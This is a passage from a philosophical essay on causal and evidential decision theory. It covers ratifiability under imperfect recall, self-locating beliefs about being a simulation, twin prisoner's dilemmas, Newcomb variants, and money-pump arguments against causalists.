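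If the driver were a halfer, he would be two-thirds confident that this was the first intersection. Exiting would then be worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so he would want to continue, and the best policy would not be ratifiable.

Thirding fails in turn if the driver reasons like an evidentialist and assumes that the probability he chooses now will apply at both intersections. Piccione and Rubinstein show that the only policy he could then stick to is exiting with probability 5/9, which is worth about 1.19. So thirding works well with CDT, and halfing with EDT. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues trace the idea behind these pairings to several earlier works, including papers by Christopher Hitchcock (2004) and Rachael Briggs (2010).

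### Why the best policy is always ratifiable

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that in any finite problem like the driver's, every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable for a causalist who uses generalised thirding. Their theorem is about one person who forgets, but it applies equally to exact copies, because a copy that can't see what the other did is in the same position as a driver who can't remember what he did at the last exit. Tewolde and colleagues likewise treat several running instances of a program as a single player with imperfect recall.

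The proof compares changing a policy slightly at every decision point with changing it at only one. Suppose Ann raises her probability of cooperating by a small amount ε at each of the decision points she can't tell apart. Each time she reaches one, she now has an extra chance ε of switching from defecting to cooperating. The chance that she switches at two or more points is of order ε², which is negligible when ε is small. The change in her expected payoff is therefore approximately the sum of the changes from switching at each point alone, weighted by the expected number of times that point occurs.

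Those weights are proportional to the thirder's credences, and a switch at one point only is exactly what CDT evaluates. Let p be her probability of cooperating, V(p) the expected payoff of the policy judged in advance, and N the expected number of decision points. Then

V′(p) = N × [U(cooperate) − U(defect)]

where V′(p) is the rate at which V changes as p rises, and U is calculated with thirding credences on the assumption that she follows the policy elsewhere. If CDT favoured a departure from the policy, a small move in that direction would raise V, and the policy could not have been the best.

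In the example with Bob, V(p) is 1.4 + 0.2p, N is 1.6, and the causal advantage of cooperating is 0.125. These values fit the formula, since 1.6 × 0.125 is 0.2, the slope of V(p).

Oesterheld and Conitzer turned this reasoning into an exact condition in 2022, which Cooper and colleagues restate. A policy is ratifiable if and only if V does not increase as one starts to move from that policy towards any act. If Ann can only cooperate or defect, and cooperates with probability p, then always cooperating is ratifiable when V′(1) ≥ 0, always defecting is ratifiable when V′(0) ≤ 0, and a policy in between is ratifiable only when V′(p) = 0.

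### Getting stuck, and needing a coin

The condition concerns only small changes, so policies that are far from the best can also satisfy it. For a simple example with exact copies, suppose that Ann and her copy both want the best for Ann, and that each can use a randomising device independent of the other's. Both decision points are certain to occur, so thirders and halfers agree on a credence of one half. With the usual payoffs, V(p) is 1 + p, and only cooperating is ratifiable.

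Now lower the payoff of a lone cooperator from 0 to −2. The value of a policy becomes

V(p) = 2p² − p + 1

Always cooperating is worth 2 and always defecting is worth 1, but both are ratifiable. If the player expects the other to defect, cooperating lowers Ann's payoff by 3 if the player is Ann and raises it by 2 if the player is the copy, for an average loss of 0.5. If the player expects the other to cooperate, cooperating lowers Ann's payoff by 1 or raises it by 4, respectively, for an average gain of 1.5. So two players who expect to defect have a reason to defect. Cooperating with probability 1/4 is also ratifiable, although it is the worst policy, worth only 0.875.

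An evidentialist halfer doesn't have this problem. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a policy is stable for her if and only if her choice in each kind of situation is best given her choices in the others. Ann and her copy face only one kind of situation, so the only stable policy is the best one. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that every policy stable for an evidentialist halfer is ratifiable for a causalist thirder, but not the reverse. So a causalist thirder may cooperate here, but the theorem gives her no reason to prefer cooperating to defecting.

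Tewolde and colleagues show that finding the best policy can be NP-hard even with a single kind of situation. Computer scientists take NP-hardness as strong evidence that no efficient method works in every case. A player can instead look for a ratifiable policy by making a series of small improvements. In this example, a player who starts with a probability of cooperating above one quarter ends up always cooperating, and one who starts below one quarter ends up always defecting.

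Next, restore the lone cooperator's payoff to 0 and raise the lone defector's from 3 to 5. Then

V(p) = 1 + 3p − 2p²

The best policy is to cooperate with probability 0.75. It is worth 2.125, compared with 2 for always cooperating, because Ann sometimes defects while her copy cooperates. It is also the only ratifiable policy. If the player is certain that the other will cooperate, she expects defecting to gain Ann 0.5, and if she is certain that the other will defect, she expects cooperating to gain Ann 1.5.

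But exact copies in the strict sense can't follow that policy, because they always make the same move. Of the two policies left, cooperating is better than defecting, but neither is ratifiable, so a causalist can't settle on either.

Cooper and colleagues describe a similar failure. A player can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. Beforehand, a predictor runs a simulation of her and puts $3 in the box that the simulation didn't take, or in a random box if it took neither. If the player and the simulation can randomise independently, the best policy is to take either box with equal probability, which is worth 50 cents on average, and this is the only ratifiable policy. If they can't, a player who takes a box always picks the same one as the simulation and loses her dollar, so the best policy is to take neither. But a player who expects to take neither concludes that, if she is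 real, one of the boxes contains $3 and she has an even chance of finding it, so she wants to take one. Cooper and colleagues conclude that their own results also need the assumption of independent randomising.

### Selfish copies

The theorem also assumes that the player wants the same things wherever she turns out to be. It assigns one utility to each complete course of events, which fits players with a named-person preference for Ann but not players with indexical preferences.

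Before the copying, someone with indexical preferences would choose a policy of cooperating. Afterwards, each copy still gains by defecting, whatever her credences, so the best policy isn't ratifiable.

One could instead treat the copies as separate players with separate payoffs. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extended Piccione and Rubinstein's approach to games with several players and proved that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind. But in the twin dilemma, defecting is dominant for each copy, so both defect in equilibrium.

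### When the other player is only similar

Cooper and colleagues ask whether a causalist can use self-locating beliefs to reach the best policy when nothing in the situation is an exact copy of her. They use a dependence function F to describe how the agent is connected to another player or a predictor. If the agent cooperates with probability p, she expects the other player to cooperate with probability F(p). F(p) is p for an exact copy and 0.2 + 0.6p for Bob, who simulates Ann with probability 0.6.

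The function describes only what the agent should expect of the other player, not how the other player comes to behave that way, and often there is no simulation. Cooper and colleagues find a set of simulations that would produce the same function, and let the agent form her credences as if someone were running them.

Their simplest example is a version of Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 75 per cent of the time. Taking one box is worth $750,000 on average, and taking both is worth $251,000. One can model this predictor as someone who tosses a coin. After heads, she decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. After tails, she simulates the player and fills the box if the simulation takes only that box. This is the Sleeping Beauty problem again, with one decision after heads and two after tails. A thirder's credence that she is the simulation is one third, and a halfer's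 is one quarter. Both take one box, because any credence above 1 in 1,001 is enough. The thirder expects to gain about $332,667 by doing so. Multiplying this by 1.5, the expected number of decisions, gives the $499,000 difference between the two policies.

A model with a fixed number of simulations can't reproduce every dependence function. The other player sees only what each simulation does, and each one cooperates with probability p. F must therefore be a polynomial that can be written in terms of p and 1 − p with no negative coefficients. One function the model can't reproduce is F(p) = 4p(1 − p), which requires the other player always to cooperate if the agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and never to cooperate if she is certain to do either. However many simulations the other player ran, an agent who was equally likely to do either might by chance defect in all of them.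 The other player couldn't distinguish her from an agent who always defects, so he would sometimes defect when F requires him to cooperate.

### Dorothea and Theodora

Their main example, the game between Dorothea and her twin Theodora, is more complicated. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Theodora has to make her choice twice, and a drug makes her forget the first time. If she defects on either occasion, it counts as defecting. Theodora reasons much as Dorothea does but is more indecisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

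F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Even when Dorothea is certain to cooperate, Theodora does so on each occasion with a probability of only five sixths.

Three simulations are enough to reproduce this function. Each time Theodora has to choose, she might simulate Dorothea three times, then copy the majority's choice with probability five sixths and make the opposite choice with probability one sixth. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea, as a thirder, is six sevenths confident that she is one of the simulations.

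If she is real, she gets 2 less by cooperating. If she is a simulation, cooperating helps the real Dorothea only if it changes the majority and Theodora also cooperates on the other occasion. The value of a policy is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², and the policies compare as follows.

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Expected payoff | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 (the lowest) | Yes |
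| about 0.88 | 2.19 (the highest) | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

Always cooperating fails the test because of the majority rule. If Dorothea expects all the other simulations to cooperate, her own vote makes no difference, so she defects in case she is real. Always defecting passes because a single cooperative simulation would also be outvoted. When she cooperates with probability 0.88, the other two simulations sometimes split, and her vote then decides the majority. At this probability, the gain from cooperating if she is a simulation exactly balances the loss if she is real. They also balance at 0.36, although the policy is at its worst there.

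As the theorem implies, the best policy is one of the ratifiable policies. But if Dorothea already expected to defect, she would have no causal reason to change her mind. If she expected to cooperate with probability 0.36, she would have no causal reason to change that policy either, even though every other policy has a higher expected payoff.

### Doing without a fixed set of simulations

In another version, Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2. If her policy is to cooperate with probability p, she actually cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. The probability that Theodora cooperates on both occasions is the same, so she cooperates on each with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). Dorothea's best policy is always to cooperate, which is worth 2.9. But √(0.8p + 0.1) isn't a polynomial in p, so no fixed number of simulations can reproduce it exactly.

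Cooper and colleagues first try an approximation in which, on each occasion, Theodora runs N simulations, observes what fraction cooperate, and applies the square-root formula to it. As N grows, the approximation improves and each simulation has less influence on Theodora. But Dorothea also becomes more confident that she is one of the simulations, and their combined influence doesn't vanish. For large enough N, always cooperating is the only ratifiable policy.

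For any continuous dependence function, the approximate problems can be chosen to have ratifiable policies that approach the best policies of the original. This proves less than it appears to, because one can also choose approximations with many tiny wiggles, so that V is momentarily flat almost everywhere and nearly any policy can be the limit of ratifiable ones. Cooper and colleagues reply that the best policy is such a limit for every series of approximations, while a poor policy may be one only for a contrived series.

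The next approach requires less of the simulations. The test for ratifiability involves only small departures from the policy that the agent expects to follow, so the model needs to be accurate only near that policy. If Dorothea expects to cooperate for certain, one simulation on each occasion is enough. She is then two thirds confident that she is a simulation. If she is, cooperating gains 1.2. If she is the real Dorothea, cooperating loses her 1.6, since the drug may override her choice. The expected gain is ⅔ × 1.2 − ⅓ × 1.6, or about 0.27, so she has no reason to defect. This approach works whenever the dependence function is differentiable, meaning that it has a definite slope everywhere.

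In this model, which simulations Dorothea believes are running can depend on the policy she expects to follow. If she expected to cooperate only half the time, she might have to suppose Theodora's simulations worked differently. Cooper and colleagues suggest that her policy is evidence about which simulations are running but doesn't cause them. This goes well beyond Neal's argument, in which the player knows how the predictor works.

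Finally, they drop the simulations. Under what they call generalised generalised thirding, the agent gives each other player or predictor a weight ρ. Her credence in being at a decision point is proportional to the expected number of times it occurs, multiplied by the weight of whoever decides there. A second function describes how her act is transformed if she is at that point. If she is "in" Theodora, for instance, her cooperating may only make Theodora more likely to cooperate. The weight and the transformation together must match the slope of F at the policy she expects to follow.

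In the version with the drug, Cooper and colleagues give Theodora a weight of 2 and Dorothea a weight of 0.8. Theodora decides twice, so Dorothea's credence that she is Dorothea is 0.8/(4 + 0.8), or one sixth. If she is Dorothea, she loses 2 by cooperating. If she is Theodora, she gains 0.6. The expected gain from cooperating is therefore ⅚ × 0.6 − ⅙ × 2, which is again one sixth. They prove that a policy is ratifiable under this rule if and only if it meets the same condition on slopes as before. The best policies are always ratifiable if F is differentiable.

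Infinitely many combinations of weights lead to the same choices, because a larger weight makes the agent more confident that she is the other player but reduces the effect of her act if she is. With the single simulations, Dorothea was one third confident that she was herself. With the weights of 2 and 0.8, she is one sixth confident, although nothing about her situation has changed. Someone who counts real simulations can be wrong about how many there are, but it is hard to see what Dorothea could be wrong about if she chose one of these credences over the other.

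The rule also agrees closely with EDT. Suppose the imperfect copy from the beginning makes the same choice as the player with probability r, and both the copy and the player want the best for the player. Then F(p) = (1 − r) + (2r − 1)p and V′(p) = 4r − 3, so the player should cooperate whenever r is above three quarters, which is also EDT's threshold.

This is because Cooper and colleagues define the best policy in an evidentialist way, by the payoff the agent should expect given that she follows it. They acknowledge that a causalist may judge a policy differently, even in advance. If a predictor relied on a player's DNA, a commitment to take only one box, made at any time after her birth, would not affect whether that box was filled. An ordinary causalist would therefore plan to take both boxes, while the policy Cooper and colleagues call ex ante optimal is to take one. For exact copies,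 this difference disappears if the agent chooses the policy before she is copied, because her choice then causes both moves.

### The poisoned wine

None of these methods works for every dependence function that jumps suddenly. In Cooper and colleagues' example, someone gives the agent a bottle of wine. The day before, a predictor worked out whether there was any chance she would drink it, and poisoned it if there was. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. The probability of poison jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as her probability of drinking rises above zero, so the best policy is never to drink.

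Suppose she expects to follow this policy. If she is the real agent, the wine is good, and she would gain 1 by drinking it. If she is instead the predictor's prediction, it doesn't matter what she does, because the real agent won't drink the wine. As long as she thinks she might be the real agent, she wants to drink, so the best policy isn't ratifiable.

To avoid this result, she would have to form strange beliefs. She could be certain that she wasn't the real agent, although the real agent definitely exists and chooses exactly as she does. Or she could give some credence to having poisoned wine in front of her, although the predictor never poisons it under the policy she expects to follow. Cooper and colleagues prove that if a way of forming self-locating beliefs excludes both kinds of belief and allows the real agent's choice to affect what she does, it cannot make the best policy ratifiable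 here.

The difficulty comes from the jump in the predictor's response at the slightest chance of drinking. If the predictor instead ran one simulation and poisoned the wine only if the simulation drank, the value of drinking with probability p would be p − 101p². The best policy would be to drink with probability 1 in 202. This policy would be ratifiable because, at that probability, the chance of enjoying good wine if she is real exactly balances the risk of poisoning the real agent if she is the simulation. In the original case, the danger comes from having a policy that permits any chance of drinking, but CDT evaluates only a single act while holding that policy fixed.

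## Are these arguments principled or ad hoc?

Several people who developed these arguments already knew which answer they wanted. Spohn became uneasy that two-boxers win so little before he found a graph that favoured one-boxing. Cooper and colleagues set out to find beliefs under which CDT would permit the best policy. That history is a reason for suspicion, but mathematicians also look for proofs of things they already believe, and this doesn't make the proofs worse. A repair to a theory is ad hoc if nothing supports it except the verdict its inventor wanted.

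### Four tests

Each argument adds a premise to the standard causal calculation, such as an earlier decision or a chance of being a simulation. Four questions help to show whether the premise is ad hoc:

- Is there any reason to accept it that doesn't mention cooperating or taking one box?
- Could someone find out whether it is true before seeing the payoffs?
- Does it still lead to sensible choices when the case changes slightly?
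- Does the agent still choose by the effects of what she does?

A theorist can check for wishful thinking by asking whether Ann's confidence that she is a simulation depends on the payoffs. If it rises whenever the reward for cooperating goes up, it is worthless. Claims about Ann's preferences need a separate check, because a theorist who says that she must care about her copy has changed the payoff table. He should have other evidence that she cares, such as her willingness to give her copy money outside the game.

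### Five cases

The arguments are easier to compare when applied to the same five cases. In "late news", selfish copies first hear of the game after the machine has copied them. In "early news", the player hears of it and decides before the copying, and she and her copy keep to the decision. "Labels" is late news, except that each copy learns which one she is. In "simulation", Bob plays whatever a single simulation of Ann chooses, and both Ann and the simulation want the best for the real Ann. In "smoking", a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke.

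The last column is for the generalised version of thirding, in which Cooper and colleagues give each other player or predictor a weight.

| Case | Early decision | Shared procedure | Doubt about who one is | Generalised weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late news | Defect: her decision affects only one move | Cooperate: one output fixes both moves | Defect: cooperating costs her 1, whoever she is | Cooperate, if "selfish" means wanting the best for one named player |
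| Early news | Cooperate: one decision causes both moves | Cooperate: one output fixes both moves | Cooperate: she has no doubt yet, but ordinary CDT suffices | Cooperate: ordinary CDT suffices |
| Labels | Defect: her decision affects only one move | Unclear: the procedure has a different input in each room | Defect: she has no doubt left | Cooperate, on the same condition, if the copies still choose alike often enough |
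| Simulation | Cooperate only if she decides before Bob scans her | Cooperate: the simulation runs her procedure | Cooperate, if her credence that she is the simulation is above one third | Cooperate: the simulation gets a weight like any copy |
| Smoking | Smoke: the gene causes her decision | Smoke: the gene doesn't run her procedure | Smoke: she knows she isn't a gene | Abstain, if the gene counts as depending on her policy |

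An evidentialist cooperates in the first four cases, as long as the labels hardly affect how the copies choose. She abstains in the last case, unless she has already learned about the gene from her desire to smoke.

The arguments in the "doubt" column add no new principle to CDT. They apply the ordinary theory to a player who doesn't know which player she is, so an orthodox causalist can accept all of their verdicts. The story gives her a reason to doubt, because both players have the same memories and see the same room, and her doubt doesn't depend on the payoffs. It goes away, as it should, when she reads a label that tells her which player she is. This kind of reasoning also doesn't always favour cooperation. It leads Neal to take one box when the predictor simulates him, take two when the predictor sorts people into categories, and defect in the prisoner's dilemma. However, it recommends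 cooperating only to players who want the best for a particular person, and the critics' complaint was about selfish players.

The argument from early decision is also principled if there really was an early decision. People make plans, machines can copy them, and anyone can check whether the plan came before the copying. The argument becomes ad hoc when Spohn extends it to players who learn of their situation late, by saying that they were committed all along. The main reason to suppose they were is that it would make one-boxing rational.

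A related repair gives advice that depends on an irrelevant detail. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) consider an agent who follows whatever policy she would have wanted to commit to before the first decision in the story. On Thursday she decides whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday a predictor scans her brain, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's boxes. Her first decision comes before the scan, so she takes one box. Without the peppermint choice, her first decision would come after the scan, and she would take both. It seems implausible that an unrelated choice should change which boxes she takes. Spohn can avoid this problem by insisting that a decision counts from the moment someone makes it, but then his argument gives no reason to cooperate to a player who decides late.

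The shared procedure also has some independent support, since the example of the two calculators has nothing to do with games. But that example only supports including the procedure in an agent's beliefs, not treating it as something she can control. Cooper and colleagues remark that the goal in this line of work is often a theory that takes one box without giving EDT's advice in medical cases, which defines the goal by the verdicts the theory should reach. They also describe the influence that such theories give the agent over both the choice and the prediction as "(pseudo-)causal". In the case with labels, Ann's computer runs the procedure on the input "you are Ann" and her copy's runs it on "you are the copy". To get cooperation, a defender has to add that changing the output for one input would change it for the other, and nobody has a general method for deciding when this is so.

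### Were the self-locating beliefs reverse-engineered?

Arguments from self-locating beliefs are the most open to the suspicion of having been worked backwards from the answer, because nobody can observe how many simulations an imaginary predictor runs. Generalised thirding is much less open to this suspicion than the weights that Cooper and colleagues later added.

Piccione and Rubinstein stated generalised thirding in 1997 for problems like the absent-minded driver's. In work on anthropic reasoning it is called the self-indication assumption, and Tewolde and colleagues use it both for the driver and for Sleeping Beauty. None of these problems requires a copy or a predictor. Cooper and colleagues also require that self-locating beliefs stay the same when only the utilities change. Suppose again that Bob simulates Ann with probability 0.6 and otherwise tosses a coin. As a thirder, Ann has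 a credence of 0.375 that she is the simulation, and she cooperates because that is above one third. If defecting gained her 1.5 instead of 1, her credence would still be 0.375, but the threshold would rise to 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43, so she would defect. Defecting would also be the better policy, by 0.3. Someone who chose the credence just to secure cooperation would have to raise it above 0.43.

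Thirding is appealing partly because of the choices that follow from it. Conitzer, for example, tests rival beliefs about Sleeping Beauty by the decisions they lead to. That part of its support isn't independent. But thirders have other arguments, including the one about Beauty's dream. And if a predictor runs simulations, a player can be right or wrong about how many there are.

This last point no longer holds when the simulations are only a model. If the model has the predictor who is right 75 per cent of the time run a simulation on tails and none on heads, a player who is a thirder is two thirds confident that she is real. Cooper and colleagues note that if some number of simulations reproduces a predictor's behaviour, so will one more, because the predictor can ignore it. If the model includes an extra simulation that the predictor always runs and always ignores, the player's credence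 that she is real falls to 40 per cent, and her expected gain from taking one box falls from about $332,667 to $199,600. She still takes one box, and Cooper and colleagues prove that such changes never affect which policies are ratifiable. But a credence should guide other decisions too. A ticket that paid $1 if she was real would be worth 67 cents to her on one model and 40 cents on the other, and no fact about the predictor would settle which price was right.

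The generalised weights were even more clearly designed to fit the desired result. Their definition ties them to the slope of the dependence function, which is what the proof about the best policy requires. Earlier work let an agent wonder whether she was somebody else only if that person had the same observations. Cooper and colleagues drop this restriction, partly because twins with shoes of different colours could otherwise fail to reach the best policy. They also consider a predictor who reads an agent's probabilities straight from her source code. They try giving the agent beliefs that directly reflect this, but find the approach unpromising because its advice is unintuitive and doesn't fit the best policy. They are open about all this, and they don't accept every assumption that would produce a match with the best policy. They rule out the strange beliefs that would have handled the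 poisoned wine, and report the failure instead.

The smoking case shows what the weights leave out. Let p be the probability that the agent smokes. With the earlier numbers, her chance of cancer is 0.2 + 0.6p, and the value of a policy is

V(p) = p − 10(0.2 + 0.6p) = −2 − 5p

The best policy on this measure is never to smoke, and the weights will lead her to it if the gene counts as something that depends on her policy. Cooper and colleagues say they don't specify how the dependence arises, "causal or otherwise". A causalist who wanted to smoke would have to exclude the gene because her policy doesn't affect it. But for the same reason, she would also have to exclude a predictor who had tested the gene and a copy who already existed.

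### The orthodox defence of defecting

Lewis would have considered these arguments unnecessary. On his view, the standard calculation is correct, defecting is rational even against a perfect replica, and a causalist who looks for a way to cooperate is trying to escape a conclusion she should accept. This position easily passes the four tests because it adds no premise, but its defenders have to explain why their advice leaves people poorer.

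In the LessWrong post *Why one-box?*, a one-boxer argues that rationality is about winning, and that irrational agents shouldn't systematically outperform rational ones. The two-boxer agrees that rationality is about winning, and that winning means ending up with the most utility. But to judge who wins, the one-boxer compares players who took one box with players who took two, while the two-boxer compares what a player got with what she would have got from the same boxes by choosing differently. Oesterheld and Conitzer report that the philosopher James Joyce defends taking both boxes by arguing that a causalist makes the best of her situation, while an evidentialist doesn't.

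In the twin dilemma, causalists get 1 each and evidentialists get 2 each. A causalist can say that she faced a copy who was going to defect, so she would have got 0 by cooperating, and that an evidentialist faced a copy who was going to cooperate, so she passed up 3 by not defecting. A critic will answer that no exact copy ever gets 3 or 0, so the causalist is comparing herself with people who can't exist. That complaint has some force, though every causal evaluation of an act involves supposing something that doesn't happen.

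Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in the causalist's favour that, for any decision theory, one can invent a problem that rewards people simply for following a different one. A lower payoff therefore doesn't by itself refute a theory. In the twin dilemma, however, payoffs depend on the players' moves and not on their theories, so two copies who cooperated out of habit would also get 2 each.

Neal tests the complaint about money on a version of the smoking case in which a lesion replaces the gene. A healthy non-smoker asks a smoker with cancer, "If you're so smart, why are ya dying?" The smoker can answer that he has the lesion through no fault of his own, and almost everyone accepts this. A causalist could similarly answer that she didn't make her copy defect. But she knows that it defected because it accepted the same argument she is defending. This doesn't give her any causal influence over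 the copy, so her calculation still stands, but it makes her result seem much less like bad luck.

### The evidentialist challenge

To an evidentialist, these changes to causal decision theory look like a gradual concession. Her theory already tells her to cooperate with an exact copy, without decision nodes, an abstract procedure or imaginary simulations. If causalists keep adding such things until they reach the same answer, she may ask why they don't simply adopt her theory.

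The charge of being ad hoc is fair against the argument from generalised weights, which gives the same threshold of three quarters as EDT for an imperfect copy. It is also largely fair against the argument from a shared procedure. It is unfair against the argument that the player decides before the copying, because her decision then causes both moves. Nor does it apply to the argument that the player might be a simulation, since she never treats her act as evidence about anyone else. If her preference is indexical, meaning that she cares only about her own payoff, she defects, while the evidentialist still cooperates.

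Causalists also have a reason not to adopt EDT, and Neal strengthens it with a smoking case. The case blocks the usual evidentialist reply that a smoker's desire already reveals the lesion. He imagines a population in which everyone wants to smoke and knows the facts, yet smokers still get more cancer. The lesion causes cancer and also inclines people to a decision rule, perhaps CDT, that recommends smoking. Because everyone has the desire, it doesn't reveal who has the lesion, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal would smoke, because abstaining doesn't remove a lesion.

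The evidentialists Eells and Arif Ahmed had already dismissed this kind of story. Eells held that a common cause can't affect which decision rule a rational person uses. Neal answers that people make mistakes about decision theory and persist in them for decades, as the debate over Newcomb's problem shows, whichever side is right. Ahmed objected that such a lesion would also have to cause smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation, which it couldn't do by changing their decision rule. But everyone in Neal's story has heard of it.

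The lesion in Neal's story influences the agent's reasoning as well as her health, much as the copying machine influences both her move and her copy's. Supporters of cooperation often say that a gene, unlike a copy, has nothing to do with how the agent decides, but they can't say that about the lesion. Anyone who would smoke in Neal's story but cooperate with a copy has to find some other difference between the two cases. The obvious one is that the copy reasons about the problem and the lesion doesn't, but a causalist will ask why that matters when the agent can't affect either.

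Neal also argues that an evidentialist would pay to find out whether she had the lesion, and would then smoke whatever the result. This seems clearly irrational to him, since she could have smoked without paying. Ahmed, discussing a similar test in Newcomb's problem, replies that the agent faces different problems before and after the test, because her act is evidence only before it. Evidentialists also sometimes have reason to bind themselves. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that if both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an evidentialist who hasn't yet looked will pay to commit herself to taking one box, because she would otherwise take both once she saw the contents.

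### A causalist who loses money

In the twin dilemma and Newcomb's problem, a causalist ends up with less than she might have had, but she doesn't lose money of her own. She wouldn't pay more than $1,000 to play Newcomb's game, because she expects the opaque box to be empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer look for a worse case, in which she gives money away although she could refuse.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time, so whichever box he takes has a 25 per cent chance of containing the $3. The box is therefore worth 75 cents to him, and he loses 25 cents on average.

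A causalist still buys a box. He can't think both that the seller probably predicted he would choose the first box and that she probably predicted he would choose the second. So he must think at least one box has at least an even chance of holding $3, which makes it worth $1.50 or more to him. Once he has chosen that box and paid, he realises that it is probably empty.

In an extended version, the seller predicts the buyer's choice on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose 25 cents by it, so he pays. He loses 20 cents for certain, when he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Causalists can explain why they would commit to one box before a predictor scans them but take two afterwards, since they lose their influence over the box's contents in between.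 That explanation doesn't apply here, because the prediction was made on Sunday and the buyer has no such influence on either Monday or Tuesday.

The seller only needs to beat chance, which answers a causalist who denies that anyone could predict him so well. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The causalist will value one of them at $1.05 or more, and she will pay out 94.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people. After about 2.2 million rounds, it had reportedly won 61 per cent more often than it had lost. A seller with a deterministic buyer's source code can predict him perfectly.

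If the seller couldn't foresee how a coin would land, a buyer who tossed one to choose between the boxes would gain 50 cents on average. But ordinary CDT never strictly favours tossing the coin, and the seller could leave both boxes empty whenever she saw him toss one.

A buyer could also avoid the loss by considering a range of probabilities instead of settling on exact ones, and judging each option by the least favorable. Each box might be the empty one, so he buys neither. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest this as a possible change to CDT, and note that he would still take both of Newcomb's boxes because that is the better option in every state. For the same reason, he would still defect against his copy. So although they call their case "devastating" for orthodox CDT, a causalist can change his theory in response to it and still not cooperate.

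Even with self-locating beliefs, the buyer may have no ratifiable option, just like an ordinary causalist. Suppose that the seller predicts by running a perfect simulation of the buyer, and that the buyer gives himself an even chance of being the simulation and wants the real buyer to end up with the most money. If he expects to decline, he has a reason to buy, as in the similar game with a simulation and two boxes. Here, buying is worth $1 on average. If he expects to take either box, he would rather take the other.

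The buyer's doubt about whether he is the real buyer or the simulation does change which choice looks best to him as he deliberates. Suppose he is sure that he will buy a box and thinks he is equally likely to choose either one. Buying is then worth 50 cents and declining $1, because if he is the simulation and declines, the seller will fill both boxes for a real buyer who is going to take one. So he should decline. But as he becomes confident that he will decline, the reason for declining disappears and he wants to buy again. If he could randomise independently of the simulation, he could settle on taking the first box, the second or neither with equal probability, and gain 67 cents on average. But an ordinary causalist with an unpredictable coin was already safe from the seller, without any doubt about who he is. And if the seller bases her prediction on age and course grades instead of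 a simulation, the buyer has no reason to think that he might be simulated.

The same kind of doubt does rescue the causalist in Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem. The problem begins with an opaque box that holds $100 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing, and a transparent box that is empty. After choosing, the player must bet on whether the prediction was right. If she bets that it was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that it was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25.

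| Plan | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet "right" | 125 | −75 |
| Take one, bet "wrong" | 75 | 75 |
| Take two, bet "right" | 25 | 25 |
| Take two, bet "wrong" | 175 | −25 |

If the predictor is right more than 75 per cent of the time, a causalist who has chosen her boxes will bet "right". But whichever boxes she took, reversing both that choice and her bet would have brought her $50 more, whatever the prediction was. Ahmed uses this against the causalists' usual objection to one-boxers, that they could have done better. Neal replies that no ordinary predictor could be that accurate, because many causalists would waver until their choice was effectively random. He finds that if the predictor simulates the player, taking one box and betting "right" is the only ratifiable plan. EDT also recommends this plan, which brings in nearly $125.

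Oesterheld and Conitzer think that Spohn's theory, like EDT, would have the buyer refuse the seller's boxes. That follows if he decides before Sunday, while his decision can still affect the prediction. He can then expect to lose 25 cents if he decides to buy and nothing if he doesn't. But on Tuesday he has to turn down two boxes that each probably contain $3 and cost only $1.
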